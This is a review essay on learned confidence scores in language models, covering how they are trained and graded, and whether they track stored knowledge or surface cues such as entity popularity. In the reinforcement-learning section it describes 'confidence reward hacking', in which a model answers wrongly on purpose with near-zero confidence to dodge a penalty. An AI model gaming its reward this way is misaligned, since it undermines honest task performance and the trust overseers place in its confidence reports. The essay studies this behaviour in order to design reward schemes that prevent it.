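# Entity popularity and surface cues as shortcuts for learned confidence in language models

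## Learned confidence and the two things it could be reading

A language model will answer a question whether or not it has the answer stored, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. To tell them apart, developers use a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an answer is correct. Some scores are by-products of how the model generates text. Others, called "learned confidence", come from training. Someone grades a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, then trains the model, or a small classifier attached to it, to predict the grade.

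A trained score can predict the grades well and still be hard to interpret, because correctness is correlated with surface cues, which are features a reader could pick up from the question without knowing anything about the model. These cues include topic, format, length and entity popularity, meaning how well known the person, place or work in the question is. For example, models tend to do better on famous people than on obscure ones, and better in some subjects than in others. Relying on such cues instead of information about what the model has stored is a shortcut.

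### Where the number comes from

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and assign a probability to each candidate for the next one. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve directly as a confidence score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that in this format the probabilities from the larger Anthropic models of that time closely matched how often the models were right. Free-form answers are harder to score because the probability is split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and every extra word lowers it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, adjusted the probability for length in LLaMA and Mistral models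 and found that it generally did not predict whether an open-ended answer was right.

A prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or it can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of "True" as the score, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Neither method involves training on whether answers are correct. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that prompting alone can work well, because models learn to imitate human writers and most people judge their own accuracy badly on unfamiliar tasks.

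The remaining methods all train on graded answers. The lightest is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so the probe can use only what the activations already contain. That includes a good deal about the question and its subject, along with any information about the answer.

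P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is an estimate made before the model answers. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from a model for each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added a small output unit to the model and fine-tuned the whole model, reading the score at the last token of the question. The target is therefore the model's success rate on the question, two thirds in this example, and the input doesn't include a proposed answer.

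Kapoor and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model, to read a question and its answer together and judge whether the answer was correct. They gathered about 20,000 graded examples from 16 benchmarks, but a thousand were enough to beat the untrained methods.

Reinforcement learning builds the confidence into the answer. Ordinary training of reasoning models pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a known fact. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted a penalty for the squared error of q. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out to

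p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p as the confidence gives the highest expected score. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the expected score. When p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while reporting 1.0 scores 0.20.

Without the point for correctness, the squared penalty would let a model answer wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing, while an honest attempt at p = 0.6 would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it can arise on practical datasets. Some schemes encourage it even with the point for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right has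 an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberate error with confidence near zero has a reward near zero. The squared penalty combined with the point for correctness avoids this problem as long as the penalty's weight is no larger than that of the correctness reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared penalty and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, alongside its confidence in the final answer.

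### Grading the score

A confidence score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 of 100 answers given 70% confidence should be right. Researchers evaluate these scores with three metrics, one of which measures only calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 22 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

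The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give about 0.5. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would worsen the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75.

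Damani and colleagues compared several kinds of score on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to reason over. The model answered about 63% of the questions correctly after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62% after training with the squared penalty.

| Confidence score | Trained to predict correctness? | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
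| Stated percentage after ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Token probability of the answer | No | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Separate model fine-tuned on graded answers | Yes | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Stated percentage after training with the squared penalty | Yes | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The untrained percentage scores like a model that claims certainty every time, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score and ECE both equal to the 37% error rate. Token probability ranks the answers best but is almost as badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the model settling on an answer during its reasoning, so that the words look nearly certain by the time it writes the answer out. The probe has a respectable ECE but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain from training is in calibration,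 and the Brier scores also need careful reading, since a forecaster who said 63% for every question would get about 0.23.

### Stored facts or kinds of question

A grade records whether an answer was right, but not why. It could be predicted from whether this particular model knows the fact, or from how often questions of that kind are answered correctly.

To illustrate the difference, Kapoor and colleagues describe someone who speaks only English and has a friend, Alice, who speaks a little of many languages. This person keeps a spreadsheet of Alice's error rate in each language. When Alice starts talking, the listener recognises the language by its sound and looks up its row to predict how likely she is to make a mistake. The prediction may be quite good even though the listener doesn't understand what she is saying. Learning the languages would take far more work but would give better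 predictions.

The spreadsheet has only one row for Portuguese, so it gives the same number to a greeting Alice has used a hundred times and a subjunctive she is making up as she goes. Similarly, a language model might have stored the birthplace of only one of two equally famous chemists. A score that depended on stored facts would differ between the questions about their birthplaces, but a score that estimated the success rate for birthplaces of famous chemists would be the same for both.

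Kadavath and colleagues raise the same worry in a footnote, conceding that P(IK) might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes question-side from model-side information. Question-side information is what different models could share, such as the subject of a question or whether it offers a choice of answers, while model-side information is specific to one model, such as whether it has the knowledge needed. The paper's examples show how easily question-side information can help predict whether an answer is correct. When LLaMA-3-8B answered ParaRel, a set of factual questions, its answers within a given domain tended to be mostly right or mostly wrong, so the domain alone predicted much of the result. Questions with two options are also easier to get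 right, since blind guessing answers half of them correctly.

These descriptions overlap but are not identical. General difficulty is the same for every model, whereas Alice's spreadsheet is about Alice, and a spreadsheet about someone else would contain different numbers. A score can therefore be fitted to one model's strengths and weaknesses, and predict that model better than it predicts any other, without containing any information about individual facts. This means that showing a score is model-specific is not enough to prove self-knowledge.

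A single example seldom shows whether a confidence score reflects what the model knows or how hard the question looks. Kadavath and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and the model gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer, a score called P(IK). The model may have lacked the fact, or the score may have been low because questions about small institutions are usually answered badly. When they put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, the score rose to 78%. The topic alone therefore doesn't determine the score, but someone who knew nothing about this model would also have raised their estimate after seeing the article.

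Training rewards the use of model-side information, provided the model can extract it and the gain in accuracy is large enough to justify learning to do so. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has fixed its answer, the objective chance of its being right is either 0 or 1. A probability in between exists only relative to some limited information, and the squared penalty does not specify which. A predictor that knows only the topic does best by stating the success rate for that topic. One that can also tell whether the fact is stored can state a sharper probability and get a higher reward. How strongly this affects models in practice is an empirical question, and their confidence may well reflect a mixture of the two kinds of information. Kapoor and colleagues offered their two mechanisms as possibly complementary and found signs of both, and Kadavath and colleagues, comparing two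 models, found a small model-specific part in P(IK). Researchers still disagreed in the summer of 2026, when *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cited studies on either side of whether models can judge their own performance.

### The human feeling of knowing

Psychologists have had a version of this argument since the 1960s. People who fail to recall a name are often sure that they know it, and this feeling predicts moderately well whether they will later pick the name out of a list. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, showed this in two small experiments and attributed it to a process that monitors what is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues that people have no such process, which would work like a disk directory that lets a computer check that a file exists without opening it.

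On the rival cue-familiarity account, the feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the question. Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed it in *Strategy selection in question answering* (1987). She and Ritter later drilled people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and had them judge quickly, before answering, whether they could retrieve each result or would have to compute it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), they report that the judgments followed how often people had seen the parts of a problem, not whether they knew its answer. Metcalfe, the other main proponent, found a similar result with word pairs. *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports that earlier exposure to the cue word raised the feeling of knowing but did not change recall. Having people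 generate the answer word during study improved recall but did not change the feeling.

Koriat's accessibility account places the source of the feeling of knowing a step later, in the attempt to remember. The feeling is stronger when more fragments come to mind and when they come faster, whether or not they are correct. He had people memorise nonsense strings of letters. The number of letters they could produce, right or wrong, correlated with later recognition at 0.58, and their feeling of knowing correlated with it at 0.55. The feeling was therefore about as accurate as a count of letters, and that accuracy did not require access to the missing string.

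Neither account depends on the question alone. Familiarity depends on what a person has met before, and fragments come from that person's memory, so both are facts about the individual, though neither directly checks the answer. A language model could have similar intermediate signals inside it. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) argue that people use both, with familiarity determining whether they search at all and the fragments mattering after that. In one of their examples, Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody answered correctly, and 42% named one of nine wrong states. Those who gave no answer still had a strong feeling that they knew it.

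## Why a score built only on cues can look well calibrated

A confidence score could depend only on the fame of the entity in the question and still have a calibration error of zero. The same is true of a score that depends only on topic, format or length. This follows from how probabilities are graded in training and evaluation.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score and stating anything else gives a worse one. The squared penalty has this property, and so does the logarithmic penalty that Tan and colleagues tested alongside it. The "true probability" is relative to the features that the predictor uses. If the model answers a share q of the questions with those features correctly and the predictor reports r for all of them, the expected squared penalty is

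q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Reporting q removes the first term, whether or not the features include information about the model's memory. If popularity is the only feature, q is the success rate for entities of that popularity. A predictor that reports this rate is calibrated because, for example, the model correctly answers 80% of the questions scored 0.8.

The remaining term, q(1 − q), includes the price of seeing so little. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate that price out by comparing the predictor with one that has richer information. The average squared penalty is then the average over all questions of

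(S − C)² + (C − Q)² + Q(1 − Q),

where S is the score, C is the share of correct answers among questions with that score, and Q is the chance of a correct answer given the richer information. The term (S − C)² is miscalibration. The term (C − Q)² is the information lost by giving one number to questions with different chances, and Q(1 − Q) is the uncertainty that even the richer information leaves. The idea is old: the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general combine a calibration part with a part for failing to tell cases apart.

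Expected calibration error estimates only miscalibration. Adjusting the scores afterwards cannot recover the lost information, because any adjustment gives every question scored 0.8 the same new score.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about famous entities, getting 80% right, and 1,000 about obscure ones, getting 20% right. Suppose also that it answers correctly 95% of the time when it has stored the relevant fact and 5% of the time when it hasn't. It must then have stored about 833 of the famous facts and 167 of the obscure ones. A popularity score assigns 0.8 to every famous question and 0.2 to every obscure one. A knowledge score assigns 0.95 to questions whose facts are stored and 0.05 to the rest, regardless of fame.

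| | Popularity score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.0475 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, famous questions only | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Average score on famous questions where the model has stored half the facts | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The popularity score's average penalty on famous questions is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and its average on obscure questions is the same. The knowledge score's average penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is 0.1125 lower, and this gap is the information-loss term. An auditor who saw only the 0.16 might be impressed, since a constant score of 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.25.

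The AUROC of 0.80 also looks respectable. Pairing each of the 1,000 correct answers with each of the 1,000 wrong ones gives a million pairs. In 680,000 of them, one question is famous and the other obscure, and the popularity score is higher for the correct answer in 640,000 of those. In the other 320,000 pairs, the two questions are equally famous, so the scores tie and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (640,000 + 160,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.80. Among famous questions alone, every pair ties, so the AUROC drops to 0.50.

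Bulut (2026) explains in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC within groups and the AUROC between them, and that a score that is constant within each group has a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5. Each of Bulut's groups contains repeated attempts at one mathematics problem. He reconstructed a published probe that uses the first few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether the attempt will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. For factual questions this grouping would be too strict, because comparing attempts at a single question also removes differences in whether the model has stored the answer. Grouping questions by popularity instead removes the cue but keeps those differences in knowledge.

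The popularity score is calibrated only for the mix of questions used to set its two numbers. Suppose an auditor selects famous entities but asks about their grandparents, and the model has stored only half of those facts, so it gets half the questions right. The popularity score still gives 0.8 to each, so its calibration error is now 0.3 and its Brier score is 0.34, worse than a constant 0.5 would get. The knowledge score averages 0.5 and remains calibrated. However, the auditor has to select questions by kind of fact, not by whether the model answered them correctly. Picking equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the original famous questions would give the knowledge score an average of 0.59, because about a fifth of the wrong answers there are errors on facts the model has stored.

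### Calibration in real models

Good average calibration does hide large errors in practice. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to the share of correct answers, but calibration varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

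They also found better calibration for popular people than for obscure ones. A pure popularity score would not have this weakness, because it is calibrated at every level of fame. Checking famous and obscure entities separately therefore cannot expose it. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) proposes requiring calibration within each group of similar questions, which has the same limit unless the groups separate questions that share the same cue, as grouping the questions about grandparents does.

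Training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the squared-penalty reward of Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The trained model's confidence also did not follow difficulty closely. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder benchmark, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. However, Damani and colleagues found better discrimination on HotpotQA with an older model, so the outcome seems to vary with the model and the task.

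Popularity can also be associated with lower accuracy. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) sorted multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option the model chose. Accuracy was 45% for the least popular choices and 3% for the most popular, while confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. Because confidence was nearly flat, this is weak evidence that popularity raises it, but it does show that confidence can stay about the same even when the popular option is usually wrong.

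### Why training may stop at the cue

Replacing popularity with knowledge would cut the squared penalty in the worked example by 70%, but popularity is easy to extract. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often entities appeared in OLMo's fully open training data. When models were prompted to judge popularity, their answers followed these counts more closely than they followed Wikipedia popularity. A trained confidence score can therefore use popularity information that the model already has.

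Neural networks can rely too much on features that are easy to extract, even when more predictive ones are available. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained small networks on 3,200 synthetic examples with two features, one much easier to extract than the other. The networks relied too much on the easy feature even when it predicted the label 85% of the time and the harder one 90%. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. A linear probe may still be affected, because the activations it uses come from a deep network. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports the same preference for easy features in transformers, the kind of network used in current language models.

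Once a model has learned the cue, most examples do little to teach it anything else. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the size of the training updates, which become very small for examples that the network already predicts well. In the worked example, popularity wrongly predicts whether the model knows the answer on only a sixth of the questions, which ask about famous facts that the model lacks or obscure ones that it has. Those questions still produce large errors, so training still pushes the model to learn more than the cue, though less strongly than before.

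The number of graded examples matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. The learner uses a fixed number of bits to describe its rule, plus more bits for every label that the rule leaves uncertain. A more complicated rule takes more bits to describe, so it is worth using only if there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than the longer description adds.

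In the worked example, the uncertainty about a grade is about 0.72 bits if you know the entity's popularity and 0.29 bits if you know whether the model has stored the fact. Predicting grades from storage instead of popularity reduces the uncertainty by about 0.44 bits per example. With a thousand graded answers, that reduction would justify a rule about 436 bits longer, and with the 20,000 that Kapoor and colleagues collected, it would justify one about 8,700 bits longer. Nobody has established how many bits a rule for detecting stored facts would take, but it might take few if the activations already mark those facts clearly.

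Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks changed which features they used as the theory predicted. The theory also implies that more data does not always solve the problem, because a large enough training set can make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that hold only in that set.

Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle, because a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. Wang and colleagues found that, before this training, three models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also proved that the update for each value is proportional to how often the model produces it. If a model almost never gives a confidence of 0.1, training therefore does little to teach it when that value is appropriate.

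Sometimes the labels remove the incentive to learn the more informative score. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, automatically grouped similar questions and trained a separate model to predict the accuracy of Vicuna or GPT-3.5 on each group. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had similarly labelled GPT-3's answers with its accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem. If the labels in the worked example were the group accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2, the popularity score would have no penalty and the knowledge score would have a penalty of 0.1125, so training would favour the less informative score. Ulmer and colleagues allowed groups as small as three questions, so their labels could keep some information about single facts.

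Averaging correctness over repeated answers to the same question gives a label that shows how often the model can answer it, though not which of the sampled answers were right. *CALIBER* (2026) considers this label appropriate for confidence given before an answer, and Kadavath and colleagues used the same kind for P(IK).

### When popularity is legitimate evidence

A model sees more text about famous people, so it is more likely to have stored facts about them. A forecaster with no better evidence should therefore use popularity to predict whether the model knows an answer.

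Even a forecaster with some information about what the model has stored should take the entity's fame into account. Suppose the model in the worked example has an internal signal that indicates correctly, 80% of the time, whether it has stored a fact. If the signal is negative, the chance of a correct answer is 0.55 for a famous entity and 0.09 for an obscure one. If the signal is positive, the chances are 0.91 and 0.45. The best possible score therefore depends heavily on fame, and this dependence disappears only as the signal becomes perfect.

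Hermann and colleagues allow for this by measuring shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the easy feature than an optimal classifier would. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead calls a feature spurious if it adds information beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. This definition fits popularity less well. In the worked example, fame adds no information once we know whether the model has stored the fact, even on the training questions. Fame would therefore not count as spurious, even if a score depended on it entirely.

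In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) analysed yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models. On factual questions, most of the variation in these judgments followed a single scale of difficulty shared between models. Performance also followed a shared scale, so they accept that judging by difficulty is in principle the right approach. But the two scales agreed mainly on questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. A confidence score based on difficulty can therefore be a poor guide on questions that only some models get right, which is where someone needs the score.

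### Holding knowledge fixed

One test that separates the two kinds of score is whether confidence stays the same across levels of popularity when the model's knowledge is held fixed, as it should. The knowledge score in the worked example passes, since it gives a stored fact 0.95 whoever the fact is about. The popularity score fails, and so does the best score based on an imperfect signal. Failing therefore shows that confidence draws on popularity, but this is a mistake only if the model had better information that the score did not use.

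Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize this kind of requirement in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property alone would not change the prediction. In one of their examples, a system that predicts a film's rating from a review fails to be invariant because its prediction changes when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". They point out that nobody can check invariance directly, because the data contain only one version of each case. Invariance to popularity is even harder to check, since making someone more famous in the training text would also change what the model knows about them, and its confidence should change with that knowledge. The comparison has to be between people the model knows equally well but who differ in fame.

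Comparing only questions that the model answered correctly is a flawed substitute, because correct answers include lucky guesses. In the worked example, guesses make up about 42 of the 200 correct answers on obscure entities and 8 of the 800 on famous ones. Among correct answers, the knowledge score therefore averages 0.76 for obscure entities and 0.94 for famous ones, even though it ignores fame. An auditor would wrongly conclude that it uses popularity. Passing the test would not prove that a score ignores popularity either. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that this type of statistical independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to being invariant.

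Researchers therefore try to estimate knowledge more directly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question and included the share of correct ones in its regressions to hold question-level knowledge fixed. This is better than a single grade, but lucky guesses still count as knowledge, so a model that picks at random between two options will seem to know the answer about half the time. If the estimate has any error, popularity can also predict the knowledge it missed, so a score based purely on knowledge would still correlate with popularity after this adjustment.

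An internal sign of familiarity cannot replace such an estimate. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish models and found that even the smallest model's activations separated familiar from unfamiliar entities about as well as the test could measure. Yet when asked about 42 well-known athletes, that model gave no fully correct answers, and the largest gave 19.

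A model can also know some facts more firmly than others. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, builds on his earlier finding that models are less likely to abandon what they know about a famous entity when a document contradicts it. So even if a model always answers two questions correctly, it may have stored one fact more firmly than the other, and higher confidence in the fact about the famous entity could be justified. Treating both facts simply as "known" would make that higher confidence look like a shortcut.

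His study comes close to applying the criterion. He took 200 questions, half about very popular entities and half about very obscure ones, and had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after reading a document with a wrong answer. Ratings tended to be 5 for popular entities and 3 for obscure ones. Within the obscure half, confidence had no correlation with popularity (−0.005) and a small one with whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the document (0.134). Across all the questions, GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with popularity than with earlier correctness (0.31 versus 0.21), while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two correlations were about equal.

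The models had no special training for these ratings, and the contradicting document may have affected the ratings. The obscure entities also differed little in popularity, which makes a correlation between popularity and the ratings hard to detect. His measure of knowledge was a single earlier answer, so it includes lucky guesses and doesn't distinguish firm memories from weak ones.

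## Measuring the cues: popularity, co-occurrence, topic and length

To check whether a confidence score depends on a cue, an auditor has to measure the cue, which is easy for question length but surprisingly hard for popularity. The auditor can then test how well the cue predicts whether the model is right, and how closely the model's confidence follows the cue. Before training on graded answers, a model's confidence may not follow a cue that predicts accuracy well, and the training would then reward the model for using it.

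### Accuracy and the training text

Language models answer more accurately when their training text has covered a fact more often. The standard evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's main entity and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count only approximates how often the training text covers the fact. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

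BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. To check whether questions about rare facts are harder in general, Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human accuracy on another question set, Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the background text in front of them, so they didn't have to remember the answers.

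A retraining experiment supports the causal claim. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference there.

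The deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall and was slightly worse in general. The researchers looked only at the affected questions, which doesn't subtract this general decline, although a slight decline is unlikely to explain a large drop. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also deletes many mentions of Dante, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the pair's frequency from that of the person's popularity.

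In the same year, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, PopQA established Wikipedia page views as a standard measure of popularity and showed that they correlate with accuracy.

### Fame and topic in newer models

Fame still affects the models of 2026, though perhaps more in how much they say than in how often they are right. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) grouped entities by their number of statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and sampled 200 from each group. They asked models to list every fact they knew about each entity, then had another model check the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. Recall is the share of reference facts that the model lists, and precision is the share of its listed facts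 that the reference text supports.

| | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

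GPT-5.4's recall rises by more than half from the least to the most popular group, while its precision barely changes. Popularity would therefore be a weak predictor of correctness among only the statements GPT-5.4 generates. But a direct question can require a fact that the model would have omitted, so popularity's usefulness to a trained confidence score may depend on whether the model can leave facts out. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision also rises in the top group. Llama 4 Scout generates so little about anyone that popularity hardly matters.

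Some of the rise in recall may come from the prompt, which included a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this hint would list more facts about famous entities even if it could recall just as many about the others. The sample also excludes truly obscure entities, since every entity had at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

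Topic made a larger difference than fame. Giordano and Razniewski scored the models on ten kinds of entity using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All three models scored highest on events and lowest on people: 0.542 against 0.232 for GPT-5.4, 0.476 against 0.186 for DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.172 against 0.042 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, yet 82% of what it did return about people was supported. The researchers suspect that safety training made it withhold information about individuals. If so, topic predicts what the model will output but is weak evidence of what it has stored.

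### Choosing a measure of popularity

Most developers keep their training text secret, so researchers estimate an entity's frequency from public figures such as page views or Wikidata counts. These can be poor substitutes. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted mentions of Wikidata entities in Dolma, the 11-terabyte open corpus behind the OLMo models. With both counts on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between an entity's mentions in Dolma and its number of Wikidata statements was only 0.291. This matters for the GPT-5.4 results, which also use Wikidata statements to group entities by popularity.

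Counting entity mentions in the corpus itself has become practical. Searching Dolma for 100 entities took He and colleagues 20 hours with an ordinary text search and 20 minutes with a compressed index. But they added up the matches for every name an entity has, so a minor village called Victoria would be credited with mentions of the queen, the lake and the Australian state. Some of the disagreement with Wikidata may therefore come from errors in the Dolma counts.

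*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* reduces this problem by having GPT-4.1 discard ambiguous names before counting. Page views then correlate with counts in OLMo's training text at 0.755. This figure is high partly because the study kept only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned of its sampled entities of each type, and any measure that can tell those two groups apart will get a high correlation. The average correlation is 0.41 among the most mentioned entities alone and 0.10 among the least mentioned. For the least mentioned people it is 0.003, so page views are almost no help in predicting which obscure people appear more often in the training text.

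Another open corpus may be a better substitute for a secret one. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in five collections, and the rank correlations between the collections' counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. All five collections are English or mostly English, and one is Wikipedia, so the agreement may not extend to a model trained largely on other languages or on synthetic text.

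A model's own token probabilities can also serve as a measure of popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* measured the average log-probability that each of 22 models assigned to the tokens of an entity's name. Its correlation with page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This measure is useful when the training text is unavailable but the token probabilities are accessible. Because it comes from the model's own weights, it can't be used to test whether a score relies only on question-side information.

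Besides choosing a source, the auditor has to decide what to count. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the question's entity alone, or of the answer alone, also correlate with accuracy, but that this correlation disappears among questions where the two appear together in fewer than five documents. A person can be famous without anyone having written about the fact in question, as with the celebrities' grandparents in the earlier example.

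Co-occurrence is a better predictor than popularity, but a reader can't measure it from the question alone, because counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence requires already having Florence in mind. The popularity of the question's entity is strictly a surface cue, whereas co-occurrence with the right answer is closer to an outside estimate of whether the model had a chance to learn the fact.

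### Separating cues that overlap

Famous entities also tend to appear more often alongside the answers to questions about them, so a simple correlation can't show which of the two matters. Partial correlation deals with this by removing what a third variable predicts. To relate confidence to popularity with co-occurrence held fixed, one predicts confidence from co-occurrence and keeps the errors, predicts popularity from co-occurrence and keeps those errors too, and correlates the two sets of errors. With c for confidence, p for popularity and o for co-occurrence, the result is

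[r(c,p) − r(c,o) × r(p,o)] / √([1 − r(c,o)²] × [1 − r(p,o)²]).

Suppose confidence correlates with popularity at 0.50 and with co-occurrence at 0.60, while popularity and co-occurrence correlate at 0.70. The partial correlation of confidence with popularity, controlling for co-occurrence, is then (0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.14, so most of the original 0.50 was shared with co-occurrence.

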